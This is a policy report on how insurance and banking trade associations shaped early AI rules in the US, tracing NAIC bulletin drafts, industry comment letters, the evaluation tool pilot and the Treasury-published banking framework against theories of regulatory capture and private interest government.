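# How sector trade associations write the first rules for AI in their industries

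## Trade associations and the ways their drafts become rules

In February 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers asked a group of state regulators to change the wording of a tool for examining how insurers use artificial intelligence. The group's chair, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner Nathan Houdek, agreed to revise one sentence, as Hilton reported in *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* (2026), but the regulators kept, at least for a trial period, a word that the insurers wanted removed.

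Insurers, banks, hospitals and law firms already use AI systems to price policies, flag fraud, draft clinical notes and search case law. Legislatures have mostly not told them how, so the organisations that represent these businesses and professions have done much of the detailed rule-writing themselves, through guidance, comments and draft bills. In the United States, the states regulate insurance, medicine and the practice of law, so one draft may be proposed in all fifty. This makes model texts important, because they are draft bulletins, acts or rules that many states can adopt with few changes.

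Many of these documents start out as soft law, meaning guidance, principles or standards that are not binding in themselves but that regulators, courts or customers may treat as the norm. For example, state regulators may use the insurance tool when they examine insurers, but they are not required to.

### Who the associations are

A trade association represents the firms of one industry, which fund it. Examples include the American Council of Life Insurers; the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members insure homes, cars and businesses; AHIP, which represents health insurers; and the American Bankers Association. A professional association, by contrast, is made up of individual practitioners, and may write ethical rules for them as well as lobby for them. The American Medical Association and the American Bar Association do both.

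The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is an association of public regulators, not a trade association. By its own account, it dates from 1871, and the chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern it. The NAIC does not regulate insurers directly. It writes model laws that states can adopt, as the trade publication Insurance Business explains, and a model law binds insurers only in states that have adopted it. Houdek's working group belongs to the NAIC, so the life insurers' request went from private firms to the officials who supervise them.

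Some bodies fit none of these descriptions. The Coalition for Health AI, for example, includes both hospital systems that buy AI products and technology companies that sell them. It is harder to say in advance whose interests such a body represents, and the answer may differ from one clause to the next.

This report also distinguishes three kinds of company that the rules affect. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A vendor sells an AI product or data to an industry, and the product often runs on a frontier developer's model. A deployer is the insurer, bank, hospital or law firm that uses the system in its work. If a hospital buys software that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into a clinical note, the hospital is the deployer, the software company is the vendor, and the company that built the underlying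 language model is the developer. The trade associations named above represent deployers, so their members may benefit when a draft asks other companies to test or disclose more.

### Routes from draft to rule

The most familiar route is the comment on a regulator's draft. Officials circulate a text, associations send back marked-up versions, and the officials decide which edits to accept. Houdek's group worked this way and invited "specific redline proposals" before the trial began. Officials control the text, but one who is short of time may find it easier to use an association's sentence than to write a new one.

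Sometimes government instead publishes a framework that the industry has largely written, as the US Treasury did with American banks. A bank examiner looking for a benchmark can then use one published under the Treasury's name, although publication does not make its controls law.

An association that drafts a model bill looks for a legislator in each state to sponsor it, then accepts the amendments that the sponsor needs to get it passed. The process is slow and uncertain, but if it succeeds, the resulting statute binds even people who never belonged to the association and had no part in the draft.

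Ethics opinions interpret existing rules. A bar association does not need a new rule on AI if it can announce that a lawyer's duties of competence and confidentiality already apply when the lawyer pastes a client's file into a chatbot. The opinion is advisory, but courts and disciplinary authorities may consult it, so a lawyer who ignores it takes a risk.

A private standard may take effect without any public official. An accrediting body can require compliance from every hospital that wants its accreditation, and a large buyer can write the same standard into its purchasing contracts. Courts may later add public force. Streeck and Schmitter (2015), in *Wspólnota, rynek, państwo*, the Polish translation of their 1985 English article on associations and social order, give the example of a standards organisation with seemingly voluntary membership. Courts later rely on its norms when they decide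 who is liable for damage, so firms that never joined have to take those norms into account too.

### Why associations write first

The plainest reason that trade associations' drafts become rules is that associations know their industries. Streeck and Schmitter argue that an association's staff are closer to its members than a state bureaucracy is, and know more about their circumstances and likely difficulties. The staff can therefore apply a rule less formally and with more attention to the individual case, and members accept it more readily. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, starts from much the same observation but is alarmed by it. He cites work on emerging technologies which finds that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate them comprehensively. Agencies then turn for guidance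 to experts in the industry they are supposed to regulate.

Associations can also act faster than legislatures. A board can adopt a policy at its next meeting, whereas a bill has to get through two chambers and an executive. Dickinson cites a tracker of more than 150 federal AI bills from the 118th Congress, which passed no general AI statute in 2023 or 2024. Over several decades, procedural requirements have made formal rulemaking so laborious that many agencies avoid it and instead issue guidance documents or rely on informal enforcement. Dickinson sees this as a loss of transparency and accountability. It also creates an opening for any association with a draft ready, since guidance goes through fewer formal steps than a regulation.

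An industry that faces a state able and willing to control it directly also gains an interest in averting that control. According to Streeck and Schmitter, this interest can be strong enough for a group to compromise on its other aims. The state has its own reasons to accept the bargain, because it can hope for cheaper and more effective enforcement in return for the control it gives up.

### Self-government under public supervision

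People have long disagreed about whether the public should welcome such bargains. In *Private interest government*, a collection on ten Western industrialised countries, Streeck and Schmitter (1985) asked whether the state could hand some public responsibilities to interest associations in particular economic sectors, an arrangement they called "private interest government". In the companion article, they treat associations as a fourth source of social order alongside community, market and state. They argue that associations work on their own principle, in which organised groups negotiate with one another and with government, then hold their members to the result.

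The process Streeck and Schmitter describe begins when an industry and a public agency disagree over whether the agency must step in, and on what terms. Under threat of intervention, the association agrees to discipline its own members. In exchange it gains public status, which gives it a share in the state's power to make and enforce binding decisions as well as a right to be consulted. Because the association now both negotiates the rule and carries it out, it has to think about enforcement while drafting. It doesn't have to be altruistic, but something it wants for its members must overlap with what the public needs. Streeck and Schmitter believe such overlaps are more common than people suppose.

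The theory is optimistic about private interest government only where the state is strong, and summaries that omit this condition misrepresent it. The public authority must keep the ability to design, monitor and control the self-governing body, and to impose direct regulation if the association fails to bring its members into line. Once an industry has taken over the agency, the threat of direct regulation disappears, and private interests control part of the state.

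Even with the condition, critics were not persuaded. *The Mirage of Neo-Corporatism* (1988) argues that private interest government would violate basic principles of democratic legitimacy and control, and that no solid theory supports the hope of better economic performance. A more practical difficulty is that the strongest examples came from Austria, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany. *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) observes that in stricter liberal systems, the constitution tolerates organised groups only if they confine themselves to lobbying and claim no right to make authoritative decisions. American trade associations mostly operate under that restriction. The life insurers, for example, could ask for a different sentence but had no vote on it. The theory applies more closely to bar associations, whose rules courts adopt and enforce,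 and to private accreditors.

Associations must also keep their members' support. Schmitter and Streeck (1999), in *The organization of business interests*, distinguish a "logic of membership", the pull of the group an association represents, from a "logic of influence", the pull of the state and other institutions it deals with. An association risks losing dues-paying firms if it offers regulators a strict rule and losing officials' attention if it offers nothing.

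*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes supervised private rule-making for frontier developers. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part. A certified developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care and would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misuse its models. The certifiers would compete with one another and would not be associations of the firms they certify. Ball recognises that certifiers might compete by being lenient, and includes safeguards against this.

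### Regulation that the industry acquires

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that governs it, and the rules work "primarily for its benefit". An industry may seek a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and legally enforced price-fixing. Cash is the least attractive of these to an industry that cannot keep newcomers out, because every new firm would claim a share. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry or occupation with enough political power would try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

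A technical standard can conceal this kind of control. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations to a payload of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station and so did not compete with the trains.

Stigler argued that the public tolerates such rules because each voter loses too little to bother learning about them, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign. He tested the argument on licensing in eleven occupations, including lawyers and physicians. States tended to license physicians earlier when a larger share of them lived in large cities, where they could presumably organise more easily. The pattern for lawyers was weaker, and the relative size of either profession made no clear difference. Stigler called these results "not robust", and more than half of his estimates across the eleven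 occupations were not statistically significant.

Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, in which an industry's own efforts steer rules or enforcement away from the public interest and towards the industry. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article. The first is that he "overclaims", and the essay's main example is his line that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". That criticism seems fair, because a weak statistical test and a set of striking cases can show that industries sometimes acquire regulation, but not that they usually do.

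Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a more modest version of the argument, from the economist Sam Peltzman, that even a rule that improves health or safety on balance may weaken competition. Large, established firms can bear the cost of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the expense of complying with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. This strengthening of established firms against rivals who find the rules harder to meet is called entrenchment. It can happen without conspiracy or bad faith, but it is not inevitable, because politics can also favour small firms. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent.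 Dickinson expects AI rules to favour large firms, and names Google and Facebook as the sort of companies likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation explains how an industry can find allies who want the same rule for moral reasons. While reviewing proposed federal regulations for a White House council, before he became executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, Yandle was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared losing costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws out of conviction, bootleggers support them because the closures remove legal competition, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory perhaps novel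 but crude. It is still useful here because a demand that a licensed professional check every AI output can come from concern for patients or clients, concern for professional incomes, or both in the same person.

Despite their different politics, these accounts all assume that associations pursue their members' interests. They disagree about whether the public authority can still credibly threaten to write a stricter rule, which will vary by industry. Motives are a poor guide to judging a clause because, as Yandle argues, sincere and self-interested supporters ask for the same wording. A clause's effects are easier to trace, and four questions help identify most of them.

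### Four questions for a clause

A clause on testing may require the hospital to test a product, the vendor to hand over its test results, or the developer to document the underlying model. All three versions can offer the same safety, but a different organization pays for the work in each.

Drafts exempt small firms, older products, low-risk uses or whole categories of business. An exemption for small firms can offset the advantage that fixed compliance costs give to large ones. An exemption that covers the proposing association's own members deserves closer scrutiny.

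When a tool fails, the loss need not fall on the party with the duty. If an AI system misreads a scan, the patient, the doctor, the hospital or the vendor may bear the loss, depending on liability law and the contracts between them. Ball's proposal would require more care of frontier developers but also shield them from some claims, so an injured person might have to recover from the customer who misused the model, or go uncompensated.

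Rules drafted by trade associations can keep newcomers out of the market, though rarely through an outright ban. More often, they require a certificate that costs a company of ten people as much as one of ten thousand, or they allow only licensed professionals to perform the task that the newcomer's product was meant to do.

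## Insurance: industry edits to the regulators' model texts

Insurers' associations have left an unusually full record of their edits, because the NAIC publishes its drafts, the letters it receives and the minutes of its open meetings. A group of state officials writes a text and "exposes" it (posts it for comment), usually for a month or two. Associations, companies, consumer groups and other regulators send letters, and some speak at a hearing. The officials then meet in private to revise the text, and may expose it again. Once they are satisfied, a parent committee votes on it, and then the NAIC's full membership votes. Each state then decides whether to adopt the text. The insurance department can issue a bulletin itself, but a model law takes effect only if the legislature passes it.

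An outsider can usually see who asked for a change and whether the officials made it, but not why, because the officials revise in private. A letter may have persuaded them, or a commissioner may have already wanted the same change.

### From principles to a bulletin

In August 2020 the NAIC adopted its first text on AI, a set of principles under which insurers should use AI that is fair and ethical, accountable, lawful, transparent, safe and secure. *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) traces them to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which 42 countries had adopted. American regulators added a passage encouraging insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination, in which a neutral factor stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. Consumer advocates worry, for example,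 that an insurer that prices by credit history may charge some racial groups more without asking anyone's race.

Insurers were meanwhile taking up AI quickly. The NAIC surveyed them by line of business, and its web page *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 88 percent of car insurers, 70 percent of home insurers, 58 percent of life insurers and 92 percent of health insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. Only about half of the home insurers had a documented governance programme that took account of the 2020 principles. Some of those staying away from AI gave "waiting for regulatory guidance" as a reason, so part of the industry had its own reason to want a text from the regulators.

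At an August 2023 hearing of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2023), its chair, Maryland's insurance commissioner Kathleen Birrane, explained that the regulators had chosen a bulletin over a model law because state law already governed insurers' decisions, whatever tools they used. A bulletin is a notice that tells the companies an insurance department licenses how the department reads existing law and what its examiners may ask to see. It creates no new legal duty. Officials from 22 states, working in four groups, had written the first draft, and the regulators had settled on guidance before the associations commented on the text.

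The October 2023 draft, the second of two that the NAIC (2023) released for comment, contains the bulletin's main features. The regulators expect every licensed insurer to keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI, covering governance, risk management and internal audit. Senior managers answer to the board for it. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, check the data and AI systems it buys, tell affected consumers that it uses AI, and match its controls to the harm that a wrong decision could cause. The draft also gives a long list of documents that an examiner may request, from training materials to vendor contracts. It ties these expectations to five existing model laws, including those on unfair trade practices and claims handling, and allows insurers to show compliance by other means.

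The NAIC adopted the bulletin on 4 December 2023. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026), 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by April 2026, and another four states had their own insurance-specific AI rules or guidance. The NAIC had already reported 24 states in July 2025, so adoption seems to have stalled at about half the states.

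### The 2023 drafts beside the letters

The first draft appeared on 17 July 2023. Ten people had signed up to speak for three minutes each at the August hearing. Six represented trade associations, three represented consumers, and one represented the American Academy of Actuaries, a professional association. The NAIC (2023) also received letters on that draft from the American Medical Association and several state insurance departments. After the second draft appeared on 13 October, most of the letters to the NAIC (2023) came from industry, including one from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells data to insurers. At the November meeting of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2023), all five speakers on the draft came from trade associations.

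The NAIC (2023) published a marked-up comparison of the July and October texts. Four of the changes relate most directly to the commenters' requests.

| Clause | July 2023 draft | October 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Written AI programme | Regulators "encourage" insurers to have one; the board adopts it | Regulators "expect" insurers to have one; senior managers answer to the board |
| Bias | Any differential treatment that favours or disfavours a person, group or attribute | Same definition, but fewer mentions of "unfair bias" elsewhere |
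| Testing for unfair outcomes | Regulators encourage it "where possible" and warn that demographic data are scarce | Regulators encourage it and drop the warning |
| Vendor contracts | Vendors keep their own AI programme, accept audits and cooperate with regulators | Vendors accept audits or supply audit reports, and cooperate with the insurer, "where appropriate and available" |

The definition of bias caused the longest argument. Insurers' business depends on treating people differently, so a definition that covers all differential treatment includes a lawful surcharge for a driver with three accidents as well as a penalty for being black. State law prohibits something narrower, "unfair discrimination". Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies correctly told the committee in November that an insurer could not reduce bias, as the draft defined it, and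 still charge by permitted risk characteristics. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted to replace the definition and every reference to bias with "unfair discrimination", and AHIP supported the change.

The regulators granted half of this request. They deleted the definition of "bias" before the final vote but left the word in five places, including a passage on "bias analysis and minimization". At the committee's last debate, on 1 December, Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, suggested replacing it in all five with "unfair discrimination", the phrase the insurers had requested. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, preferred to strike the word because regulators did not agree on what it meant. The committee also considered "statistical bias", according to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text*, then left the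 text unchanged so that the states could have their guidance. Iowa abstained. The bulletin therefore instructs insurers to look for bias but no longer defines it. If an insurer reads the word as meaning unfair discrimination, an examiner can still ask for more.

The regulators rejected the property and casualty insurers' position on testing. The July draft included a sentence saying that a lack of reliable demographic data made it hard to test directly whether AI decisions were lawful. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association wanted the bulletin to reflect that difficulty, and worried that insurers would have to collect data the public would not want them to hold. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America objected that the regulators were wrong to tell insurers in the draft that testing might not be feasible. Brendan Bridgeland of the Center for Insurance Research asked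 the regulators to delete the sentence, saying it undermined their authority. They did, and in November the property and casualty association complained that they had replaced it with encouragement to test.

The consumer representatives had wanted much more than a deletion. Birnbaum argued that people had tested for racial bias in housing, employment and credit for five decades, so regulators did not need to invent a method. He asked them to define proxy discrimination, specify at least one uniform test, have insurers report the results and set a threshold for failure. He compared relying on the bulletin to supervising an insurer's solvency by reading its governance manual, when regulators actually use a standard measure of capital that lets them compare hundreds of companies. The October draft included none of his four requests. Two years after the first hearing, Jane Tran of Sixfold, which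 sells AI for underwriting, told the same committee that the bulletin encouraged bias testing without detailing what regulators expected.

An insurer that chooses to test its models for discrimination pays for the work and may find a problem it then has to fix. If it does not test, customers bear the loss from any discrimination it misses, and they are unlikely to know that a model treated them differently. Smaller insurers benefit from the lack of a compulsory test because they would have fewer policies over which to spread its cost.

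The consumer side did better on the written programme. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor and consumer representative, had said that a written programme should be a minimum standard, and in October the regulators changed the text so that insurers were "expected" rather than "encouraged" to have one. Other edits made the programme less demanding for insurers. The regulators no longer asked the board to adopt it, and they changed a list of governance items that insurers "should address" to one they should "consider addressing". They also added wording on the need to protect trade secrets, after the mutual insurers' association had asked for stronger safeguards for industry information.

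### The clause on vendor contracts

The closest match between a request and an edit concerns vendors. In July, the regulators wanted insurers to consider contracts requiring vendors to maintain AI programmes that met the standard expected of the insurer, submit to audits and cooperate with the insurer's regulators. The American Council of Life Insurers called the oversight impractical and said the new contractual obligations would be hard on small and mid-sized companies. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association raised the same problem for its smaller members, and the National Alliance of Life Companies pointed out that small insurers have less power than large ones to change vendors' terms. In September, the Insured Retirement Institute (2023), whose members sell annuities and other retirement products, wrote that the bulletin should recognise that vendors might refuse to hand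 over proprietary information about their data or models.

The October draft did so with the words "where appropriate and available". It also dropped the vendor's own AI programme from the list of contract terms and changed the July draft's request for cooperation with regulators to a request for cooperation with the insurer.

The main effect of the change was to shift work from vendors to insurers. The July draft would have required a vendor to build and run an AI programme as a condition of the sale. Under the October draft, the insurer had to find out what it could and decide whether that was enough. An insurer that could not get the contract terms could say they were unavailable, which in effect exempted insurers with little bargaining power. The insurer is still legally responsible to the regulator and the customer for a decision made with a vendor's model, and can recover from the vendor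 only what the contract allows. The softer clause removed a cost that might have kept start-ups from selling to insurers, but it also made it easier for large vendors to refuse audits. The insurers' associations asked for the change, but vendors may have gained more from it than insurers.

Practice has since moved partway back towards the July draft. Tran said in 2025 that Sixfold had seen a contract that included expectations about complying with the bulletin. Mayer Brown reports that panellists at the NAIC's spring 2026 meeting said insurers were pressing vendors harder for information about their AI governance and that vendors had become more forthcoming. The NAIC is also working on a vendor registry, an idea similar to one that Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, raised at the August 2023 hearing.

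The Insured Retirement Institute had less success with its other request, for one standard for predictive models trained on labelled data and another for systems such as ChatGPT, whose output people cannot fully supervise. The regulators added a definition of generative AI and a note that testing should suit the kind of system, but kept a single set of expectations. The American Council of Life Insurers then asked them to delete the new definition, saying the bulletin did not use the term, although the note on testing did.

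### Whether to write a binding law

In May 2025, the NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group asked for views on a possible model law. According to Mayer Brown's *Big Data And Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), the group proposed three pillars (governance, transparency and accountability) and asked whether a law should cover every line of insurance, extend to vendors and allow for company size. The minutes of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025) record 33 written responses, from state insurance departments, consumer representatives, medical groups, trade associations, technology companies and consultants. Speakers from 15 organisations then addressed the working group in August.

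Nearly all the trade associations argued against a new model law on AI. Klarkowski said that AI was a tool like a calculator or a spreadsheet, and that existing model laws already governed what insurers use it for. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association listed the remedies available when something goes wrong: complaints, lawsuits, examinations and penalties up to the loss of a licence. AHIP, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association and the American Council of Life Insurers all called a model law premature, because nobody had yet identified the gap it would fill. The American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology firms, noted that the Justice Department had recently used ordinary antitrust law to settle a case against a large property manager over AI tools used in price-fixing.

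Some regulators agreed. New Hampshire's department said it already had the authority it needed, and Virginia's wanted to spend limited staff time on getting more states to adopt the bulletin. But Colorado's wanted to keep working towards a law that would include quantitative testing of outcomes.

Consumer advocates replied that a general prohibition gives insurers no method for finding violations and customers no way to notice them. Lucy Culp of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society wanted a common minimum standard across the states and consistent testing, since insurers that govern themselves will test in different ways. Kochenburger proposed adding consumer rights as a fourth pillar, so that people could learn what data an insurer uses about them, including social media posts and shopping habits, and correct mistakes. He also wanted insurers to remain accountable for outcomes when a vendor had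 built the system.

The industry has a strong argument that existing law applies to AI, but it is less persuasive about how violations would be detected. Antitrust law was enough in the property manager's case because investigators had found the conduct. A customer who gets a high insurance quote has little reason to suspect a model, and therefore little reason to complain. The insurers' point about gaps also depends on someone looking for them, and examiners had only begun to do that.

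The associations had fought over the bulletin's wording in 2023, but in 2025 the life insurers, AHIP, the Insured Retirement Institute and the American InsurTech Council all recommended that more states adopt it, as a better alternative to a law. This is roughly what Streeck and Schmitter would expect of an industry that faces a credible threat of direct control, though it is unclear how credible the threat was. Humphreys, who chaired the working group, stressed that he had never said the group would write a law. In September 2025, Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, called progress towards model laws or regulations "vitally important", while Ommen thought it premature. At its spring 2026 meeting, the group was discussing how to put the bulletin into practice.

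### The evaluation tool and its pilot

Instead of a law, the working group developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can send to insurers. It has four parts, called exhibits:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI models a company uses, what they do, which of them affect consumers or finances directly, and whether they have led to complaints.
- Exhibit B covers governance, including the company's checks on vendors.
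- Exhibit C asks how the company built, tested and reviewed its high-risk models, and how far people are involved in their decisions.
- Exhibit D covers the data that goes into them.

Several of those who thought a law premature had suggested that the group concentrate on this tool, but they were less pleased with the plan to pilot it. In December 2025, trade groups for life, health, property and casualty, mutual and reinsurance companies sent a joint letter, quoted in Hilton (2025), *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. They complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no defined duration, and might expose companies to penalties for what their answers revealed. They asked regulators to make participation voluntary for companies and to use the answers only to improve the tool.

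The associations' main request appears to have failed. When the pilot began in March 2026, regulators in 12 states chose the companies and planned to use the tool in market conduct examinations, financial examinations and general inquiries. The associations did get an end date of September 2026, and regulators agreed to begin after 1 March so insurers could finish their annual financial statements first.

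In February 2026, Karin Gyger of the American Council of Life Insurers asked the regulators to make clear that the tool's references to governance and risk assessment frameworks did not create new regulatory requirements. Houdek agreed to revise the sentence. The regulators gave up little, since the tool was already optional, but insurers can cite the revised sentence if an examiner later treats a framework as mandatory.

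Gyger also asked the regulators to remove "augment" from a description of models that "augment or automate" decisions. A model automates a decision when it approves or refuses an application by itself, and augments one when it gives an underwriter a score or a summary and the underwriter decides. She argued that the word could extend the tool beyond systems that directly affect consumers. Hilton reported that the regulators kept it for the pilot and said they might narrow the scope afterwards.

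That deletion would have created the widest exemption of any edit in this history. An insurer could have left a system out of its answers by having an employee make the final decision, even if that employee rarely disagreed with the model. Insurers would have had less paperwork, and some vendors would have escaped scrutiny. Sixfold's product, for example, picks out facts for underwriters and leaves the decision to them. If an underwriter had trusted a misleading summary and refused an applicant, the applicant would have borne the loss, and examiners would have been less likely to find the cause. The life insurers' concern about volume is reasonable, because almost any office software now augments somebody's decision. A threshold based on how much the model's output influences the result would address that concern better than deleting the word.

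The American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected to the phrase "directly or indirectly" on similar grounds. Miguel Romero of the NAIC replied that the two can be hard to tell apart and that regulators wanted to start with a broad inquiry before narrowing it. There is little sign of narrowing so far. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is broadening the pilot amid growing concern about AI from within the AI industry. NAIC staff have also proposed a compliance report in which insurers would show how they follow the bulletin, with a section on bias testing. If regulators adopt it, insurers will have to explain how they test for bias, which they tried to have removed from the text in autumn 2023. In April 2026, the NAIC expected to adopt a revised tool at its fall meeting.

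### Commissioners who leave for industry

Consumer groups attribute the bulletin's omissions to Birrane, who joined the Maryland insurance administration from the law firm DLA Piper in 2020. She returned to the firm four years later and now leads its American insurance regulatory practice. Her biography there describes her as the bulletin's primary author. In *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025), Birnbaum blamed her for stopping or slowing work on consumer protection "on virtually every front", and said that the bulletin told insurers to obey the law without telling them how.

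The campaign group Public Citizen broadened the charge. It took a petition with more than 4,300 signatures to the NAIC's summer 2025 meeting, along with a pledge for commissioners, which none of them signed. The pledge would have committed them to accept no gifts, travel or campaign contributions, not to negotiate for jobs while in office, and not to lobby for two years after leaving it.

Birrane rejected the accusation. She told Hilton (2025), in *Regulators defend close relationships with industry*, that she already had a great practice before she took office and had stayed two years longer than planned because she cared about the work. She said the bulletin left out proxy discrimination because regulators fundamentally disagreed about the concept and would not have adopted a text that addressed it. The NAIC answered that every regulator is subject to their own state's ethics laws and that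 it has a long-standing conflict-of-interest policy. That policy does not cover regulators who leave office and immediately lobby their former colleagues.

Much of the public record fits Birrane's account. Ommen and Conway still disagreed about the next step two years after the bulletin, and the committee struck the caveat on testing that property and casualty insurers wanted to keep while Birrane chaired it. Her return to private practice does not show that she wrote any clause with a future client in mind. Birnbaum's claim that she held work back is hard to check because the committee made its revisions in private. The case for a waiting period doesn't depend on whether that claim is true, because a commissioner who may want a job in the industry has a reason to avoid offending it, whether or not any particular commissioner acts on it.

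### Rules made outside the NAIC

States can go further without waiting for the NAIC. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. In May 2023, the state's insurance division released a revised draft of a governance rule implementing part of that law, according to Willkie's *NAIC Releases Draft Model Bulletin on the Use of AI by Insurers* (2023). The NAIC released its draft bulletin for comment seven weeks later. Life insurers in Colorado had a binding rule by the end of 2023, a year in which most other states were still deciding whether to issue guidance.

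State legislators have their own association, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which writes model acts for its members to introduce in their own states. Unlike a bulletin, a model act can impose new duties on insurers once a state enacts it. In the summer of 2025, the council took up a Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence. New York Assemblyman Jarett Gandolfo said the work would give legislatures leadership and guidance. The council had not finished the text by that December.

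Connecticut's December 2026 proposal addresses the point that the NAIC left open. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports that insurers would have to keep testing the AI they use for those purposes and have a way to halt any action that an AI system takes without authorisation. The October 2023 draft, written mainly with predictive models in mind, has no equivalent requirement to halt unauthorised actions.

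In Europe, insurers argued about which of their AI systems the EU AI Act should classify as high-risk, which carry binding duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission left insurance off the high-risk list in its 2021 proposal. Later that year, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, the body that represents national governments, suggested adding premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurers' associations, opposed a broad high-risk label for the industry. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lists only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It leaves out motor insurance, home insurance and claims handling, which the American bulletin covers, though that bulletin is not binding.

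## Banking: an industry control framework published with the Treasury

The banking industry helped write the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury published in February 2026, whereas insurers' associations marked up a text that state officials had written. Two months later, the federal bank regulators replaced the guidance their examiners had long used to judge banks' models. The new guidance left out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions on a user's behalf). For most of 2026, banks could find detailed advice on controlling such systems in the industry's framework but not in federal supervisory guidance.

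### The Cyber Risk Institute

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit organisation in Washington, co-wrote the framework. A coalition of 31 financial institutions and trade associations announced the institute's creation in May 2020, according to *New Industry Coalition to Support Banks' Cyber Risk, Compliance Efforts* (2020) in the American Bankers Association's *Banking Journal*. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association of large banks, led the coalition, and the American Bankers Association joined it. Josh Magri, the Cyber Risk Institute's chief executive, previously ran the Bank Policy Institute's regulatory and advocacy work on cybersecurity and new technology, according to a biography published by ASIFMA, a trade association for Asian securities firms.

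The founders wanted to spend less time answering regulators. DTCC, a company that settles securities trades, helped found the institute. Its paper *The CRI Coalition* cites a survey in which banks' security chiefs reported spending up to 40 percent of their time on compliance requests. The institute took over the Cyber Profile, which the American Bankers Association and other trade groups had developed and some large banks already used. The Profile condensed many overlapping rules and questionnaires into 277 statements. A bank could complete them once and show the answers to several regulators, who could then compare similar banks more easily. This saved banks money and gave supervisors better information. Streeck and Schmitter thought this kind of overlap between private and public interests was common.

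The institute mainly writes standards, but it is a trade association in that its member firms fund and control it. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced by the data site Siviq, shows that membership dues supplied $3.59 million of its $3.68 million in revenue. Members elect the board through a tier system set out in the bylaws. Mitchell (2023), in *Financial sector's Cyber Risk Institute adds security veterans to board of directors*, reported on three new directors, the security chiefs of FirstBank, PNC and Morgan Stanley's US banks. In 2024 the institute also paid the Bank Policy Institute about $391,000 for seconded staff and shared administration.

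Regulators had already steered banks towards the institute's work once. In 2015, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which bank regulators coordinate their examinations, released a voluntary tool for assessing cybersecurity. The FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* announced that the council would withdraw the tool on 31 August 2025. In a passage quoted in the Center for Internet Security's *FFIEC CAT Sunset*, the statement suggested that banks consider industry resources instead, including the institute's Cyber Profile. That same month the council hosted a webinar on the Profile, but no regulator ordered banks to use it.

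### The sector council and the Treasury

The institute worked on the AI framework with a larger body, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the council as an industry-led non-profit with more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the American Council of Life Insurers. Deborah Guild of PNC chairs it, and Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute is vice chair. A Treasury official chairs the council's public counterpart, a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory organisations. Together the council and the committee set up the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, which developed the framework and a glossary of AI terms.

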